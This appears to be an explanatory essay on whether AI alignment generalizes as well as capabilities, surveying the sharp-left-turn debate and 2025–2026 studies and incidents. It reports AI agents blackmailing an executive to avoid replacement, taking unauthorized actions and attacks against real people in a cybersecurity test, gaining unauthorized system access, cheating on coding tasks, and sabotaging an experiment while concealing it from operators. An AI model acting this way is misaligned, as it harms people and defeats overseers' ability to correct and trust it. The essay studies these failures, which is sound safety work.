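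These are good reasons to expect capable AIs to understand human values. Soares expects that too, but he worries about what such an AI will be motivated to do. People understand genetic fitness without pursuing it. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a language model doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say.

Millidge's case is weaker because a learned judge may not reliably control what the AI does. He admits he does not completely understand how to instill values in the part of an agent that acts without explicit planning. He also warns that an agent trained directly against a reward model can find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, especially if the agent is more powerful than the reward model. A judge and an actor can also learn different proxies, as the CoinRun agent's critic and actor did.

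Millidge and Soares also address different questions. Millidge compares how hard it is to judge an outcome with how hard it is to achieve it, while Soares asks whether an AI's motives will survive a large increase in its capabilities. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, tries to reconcile their views by asking how much the AI does on its own.

Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on those. An AI that could do this by itself, in any field, would keep discovering options that nobody had considered when training it. Its own progress would cause the distribution shift, just as the agents that kept collecting shields had caused theirs, on a tiny scale, by destroying the monsters.

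If humans take part in every round of discovery, they can say what they think of each new option. Byrnes, for example, is already against making a "super-plague", though he doesn't know how to make one. Such feedback lets alignment generalize further than capabilities, as Millidge expects. If the AI goes through many rounds alone, its original motives have to keep working through many changes, and Soares's prediction becomes more plausible.

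Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev resembles a programmer who writes a reward function, and each person's lifetime of learning resembles an AI's training. She wants humans to pass on their genes, so she gives them innate drives, such as a taste for sugar, and tests her design in Africa. Then she leaves them alone until 2025, when she returns to find ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Ev need not be disappointed, since humans have not died out and most still want children, as Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out in Byrnes's summary of their views. Byrnes replies that one can make up any goal for Ev, and that her surprise at the outcome is what matters.

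Byrnes considers it an important difference that developers can supervise their AIs much more closely than Ev did. He still leans toward pessimism, because he expects people to build AIs that make discoveries without human involvement. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree, but he did not rule out that they might within a year. He expects the change to happen more gradually than it would within a single training run.

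If Byrnes is right, the gap between competence and goals depends on how far an AI's discoveries run ahead of human feedback, and greater capability does not widen it by itself. A weaker system left alone for a long time might become misaligned even if a very capable one might stay aligned under close supervision. Capability still matters because it makes supervision harder and gives people reasons to supervise less.

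### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on an attractor and more on unpredictability. Soares explained the book's food analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and a small mismatch became a large one. In the book, he and Yudkowsky call such mismatches "complications". Some may appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs, too late for its developers to find and fix them. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

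*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a central claim needs much more justification. The criticism is fair, because being unable to predict an AI's goals does not mean they will almost certainly be bad. That conclusion also requires evidence that acceptable goals are a tiny share of those training is likely to produce, which the examples from evolution cannot establish.

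The philosopher William MacAskill argued in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They are trying to produce good behavior in new situations, and they can test an AI in many environments, shape it in detail, partly inspect its internals, and train it not to seek power. Defenders of the book answer that the most important environment is the one in which an AI really could take over, and that nobody can test this safely or fake it convincingly. In later comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that present safety work will prove insufficient, even if it may. He puts the risk at roughly 1 to 10 percent.

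Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, prefers an analogy with animal breeding. He suggests that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, humans would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behavior. The process might break down only far beyond current human abilities. Unlike evolution, breeding is deliberate, but this analogy too leaves open what happens when the animals become much more capable than the breeders.

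In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier focuses on how quickly AI would become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replies that this requires a sharp break between current AIs and dangerous ones, since otherwise people could learn from earlier failures, yet the book spends only two sentences of its introduction on such a rapid takeoff. Yudkowsky has said that his arguments do not depend on a rapid takeoff. He is right that a gradual turn could still end badly, as the division by Krakovna and colleagues shows. But without a sudden break, it is much harder to justify near-certainty that people will fail to respond. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) likewise calls overnight superintelligence the weakest part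 of the book's case. Its reviewer was still unsure after reading the book whether people could safely shape what an AI wants.

### Could evidence refute the prediction?

Soares anticipated the charge that his claim is unfalsifiable. He wrote in 2022 that language models might learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and that this would be little evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment. He observed that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness.

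It is reasonable to say in advance which results one would find uninformative. In Soares's story, OpenMind's tests go well until the sharp left turn, so he would expect good results whether or not the turn is coming. But good results can still be evidence against his prediction. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives the prediction a 50 percent chance of being true, and expects a model to pass some alignment test with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.99 if it is false. A pass should lower their estimate only to 49 percent, while a failure should raise it to 83 percent. They can learn more from a failure than from a pass without being inconsistent, but ten independent passes would still lower the estimate to about 40 percent. Soares could reply that such tests are not independent, because before the turn they would all succeed for the same reason.

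Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a less defensible asymmetry in how they treat evidence, calling their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". They cite Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile to a journalist, as an example of AIs developing in alien ways, but don't mention that developers have since made such open hostility very rare. Collier agrees that these fixes may not work on more capable systems, but if Sydney's behavior is evidence about future AIs, so is the success in correcting it.

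Soares names three things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. He might also change his mind if AIs passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would convince him, though too late to affect what he works on. His prediction is therefore falsifiable in principle, but he has not agreed that any specific earlier result would refute it. He concedes that skeptics will probably remain skeptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, and he calls this property of his model inconvenient.

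Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", gives a reason for not drawing strong conclusions from present successes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing their work directly, so the problem of overseeing systems beyond human understanding had not yet arisen.

Parts of the prediction can be tested sooner. Pope proposed taking an alignment technique and an advance in capabilities, applying both to a model, and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Repeating the test with increasingly large advances would give direct evidence on whether alignment techniques fail as capabilities generalize. Byrnes's account is a reason to also vary how long the system works and learns without human feedback.

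## What do language models of 2025 and 2026 show about how far alignment generalizes?

### Chat training and the blackmail tests

Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, consisted almost entirely of conversations. But the models could also work as agents, using software tools to read files, send emails and run programs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this gap in the safety training was largely responsible for the models' agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its assigned goal.

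In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for this failure. In one scenario, a model manages email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that the company is changing direction, that an executive plans to replace it that day, and that the executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. The experimenters designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only way to succeed, so these rates don't predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

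Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or training for other skills might have generalized badly. The third possibility is that the safety training didn't cover situations like these, so the model fell back on its pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, which includes many stories about hostile AIs. They favor this third explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Further reinforcement learning also made a smaller model behave better. But that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't rule out that training for other skills contributed.

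If the diagnosis is right, the blackmail is goal misgeneralization in the behavioral sense that Shah and colleagues use. In a new setting, the models kept their skills but not the harmlessness they had shown in conversation, and a little extra training made them behave well. The feedback was also flawed, because the model Anthropic used to score responses was a poor judge of such dilemmas. This would make it a case of bad feedback instead only if training had included many such dilemmas, and hardly any of the safety training did.

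This episode fits Soares's prediction in one respect, because competence extended to the new setting and alignment did not. But he expects capabilities to generalize far beyond training, whereas developers have been training models on a rapidly growing range of tasks. Here safety training had not kept up with skills training, which is a more ordinary problem than the one Soares predicts.

### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

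Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. In three tests, the model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs. They generated thousands of dilemmas that were near-copies of the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action, but the average fell only to 15 percent.

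Next they instructed Claude to consider its ethical obligations while it wrote the responses, then removed this instruction before training on them. The responses reached the same decisions as before but explained the values behind those decisions, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With almost three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it fell to about 1 percent.

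A set of advice-giving dialogues with only 3 million tokens worked as well as the larger set with 85 million, even though the dialogues involved no tools and no threat to the model. In them, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The quality of the dialogues mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the rate was 19 percent.

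The advice dialogues worked even though they were also ordinary chat, so a lack of agentic examples can't fully explain why earlier safety training failed to carry over. The content of the conversations must have mattered too. Still, the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of useless tools and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises.

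A good test score can mislead. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail scenario, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not train on those copies. Good test results misled Soares's fictional OpenMind team in the same way. Unlike that team, Anthropic could detect the problem with other tests, and the advice dialogues also improved behavior on a broader assessment.

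These results favor the view that alignment can generalize widely if developers teach it well. Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so it could not have recognized them from its training data. But most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

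### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

A model trained on examples of good behavior could often learn any of several reasons for that behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which reason a model learns. They trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec (a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave) and the reasons behind it. This stage, called midtraining, comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behavior.

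They demonstrated the method with two copies of the small model Llama 3.1-8B. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no wider reason. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that cited pro-American values. Afterward, the copy trained on affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on pro-American values endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

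If the designers had wanted a model that values affordability, the pro-American model would be a case of goal misgeneralization, since every cheese example it trained on was correct. The examples fit either value, much as the earlier agent's training fit seeking either yellow things or lines. This evidence supports Soares's claim that correct examples can fail to determine a model's values. But the experimenters could change the model's earlier training to choose which value it learned.

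Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and fine-tuned the models only on short conversations. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the average rate of misbehavior from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without midtraining, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent. With enough data, though, this simpler method nearly caught up on Qwen3-32B. Misbehavior approached zero with both methods, so the test was too easy to show whether midtraining still helped.

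Models trained on a spec with only rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Adding an explanation of the values behind each rule reduced the rate of this from 20 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 6 percent to zero in Qwen3-32B. Adding more detailed rules instead reduced the rate to 12 and 2 percent, respectively.

### When stories about good AIs made little difference

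OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found much weaker effects. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices and another on the same number about AIs that make bad choices, while the third skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

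On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. The copy trained on good AIs did better on a blackmail test, but the copy trained on bad AIs did better on a benchmark of difficult moral tradeoffs. In agent tests, which checked for behaviors including secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

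OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents and Li and colleagues used 41 million, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain why their results differ. But OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs rather than the model's own spec, and OpenAI didn't follow them with fine-tuning on good behavior. Li and colleagues found that documents without such fine-tuning achieved far less than the two together. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this only with tasks aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning was aimed at reasoning skills. It is therefore still uncertain whether values taught through documents survive heavy training for capabilities.

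Alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, even though that training rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. This is evidence against the idea that greater skill by itself weakens good behavior. The blackmail result is relevant to Soares's expectation that restraints will fail where a system has reasons to preserve itself, but it comes from only one scenario. These copies also had no safety training to weaken.

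OpenAI's evaluations cover more than one kind of failure. Cheating on an impossible coding task is specification gaming, because the model passes the task's tests without solving the problem. The cause of the blackmail is unknown. Nobody had trained these copies to be harmless, so we can't say that they learned harmlessness in one setting and failed to apply it in another.

### Bad behavior can spread too

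Training a model to behave badly on one task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarizes experiments that Jan Betley and colleagues published in Nature in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and also found it in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

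The experimenters trained the model to write insecure code, and it did, but it also behaved badly elsewhere. This is not goal misgeneralization after correct feedback, because the training rewarded insecure code. It is not specification gaming either, because the model wrote the code it was meant to write.

Emergent misalignment supports part of the optimists' case by showing that a narrow lesson can change a model's behavior in very different situations. The advice dialogues had the same kind of effect in the opposite direction. But wide generalization helps only if the lesson is good, because bad behavior that a developer accidentally rewards in one area may spread to others. Emergent misalignment was also incomplete, as the model still answered most of the unrelated questions acceptably.

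### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, though it found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated reruns, Mythos 5 often continued even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people.

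Mythos 5 could judge an action correctly and still act against that judgment. Five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared also often acted against their own stated judgment. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they would need details of the training to confirm this. The gap between judgment and action is a problem for Millidge's argument that alignment should generalize further than capabilities because judging is easier than doing.

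The cause of the incident has not been determined. Some of the behavior looks like specification gaming, since the agents had a goal and no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. But UK AISI points out that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

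We can call Mythos 5's behavior goal misgeneralization only if we know that the feedback in training was correct. Anthropic looked for such a cause after four other incidents, in which Mythos 5 and three other Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it could not trace this habit to a single cause. The habit appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded it. Adding more alignment exercises made it rarer. These findings are some evidence that the cause was a gap in training rather than a flawed reward, but they cover only one habit and do not fully explain why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

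### Coherent wrong goals or inconsistent errors?

A model's failures are coherent if the same unintended goal explains its behavior across many situations, and incoherent if its behavior varies between runs or settings in ways that no single goal explains. Both kinds can cause harm, but Soares's argument depends much more on coherent failures, because incoherent ones would not give a system a lasting reason to resist shutdown.

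Within a single task, Mythos 5 behaved fairly consistently. Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. This behavior fits the rule "finish the task unless told not to" well, but it was inconsistent with the values Mythos 5 stated when asked about the same situation. In the four other incidents, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. The behavioral objective in these cases seems to have come from the task, and there is no evidence that it would have lasted after the task ended.

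In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model understood that it was in conflict with its operators and still pursued its own aim. In one simulation, the model is a research agent that has objected to an experiment on another AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one of the concealed cases, it reasoned that open resistance would fail. This looks more like coherent pursuit of an unintended goal than an ordinary mistake, but we can't tell whether it is goal misgeneralization because we don't know what feedback Gemini received in training. Gemini also said in 12 of the 20 runs that the scenario might be a test.

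GPT-5.5 was much less consistent in a simulation about a startup founder who hides a payment from investors. In one run it helped him mislead them and altered a financial record. In another it refused to send the misleading notice. In a third it sent the notice, then disobeyed him by warning the investors. Neither a fixed goal of obeying the user nor one of protecting investors would produce all three outcomes. Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures, so their examples can't show whether coherent or incoherent failures are more common.

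There is also no clear trend as models improve. In one simulation based on the earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This would not happen if alignment fell further behind with every increase in capability. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues found an even larger improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, but they think it may partly reflect the model's greater awareness that someone could be testing its alignment.
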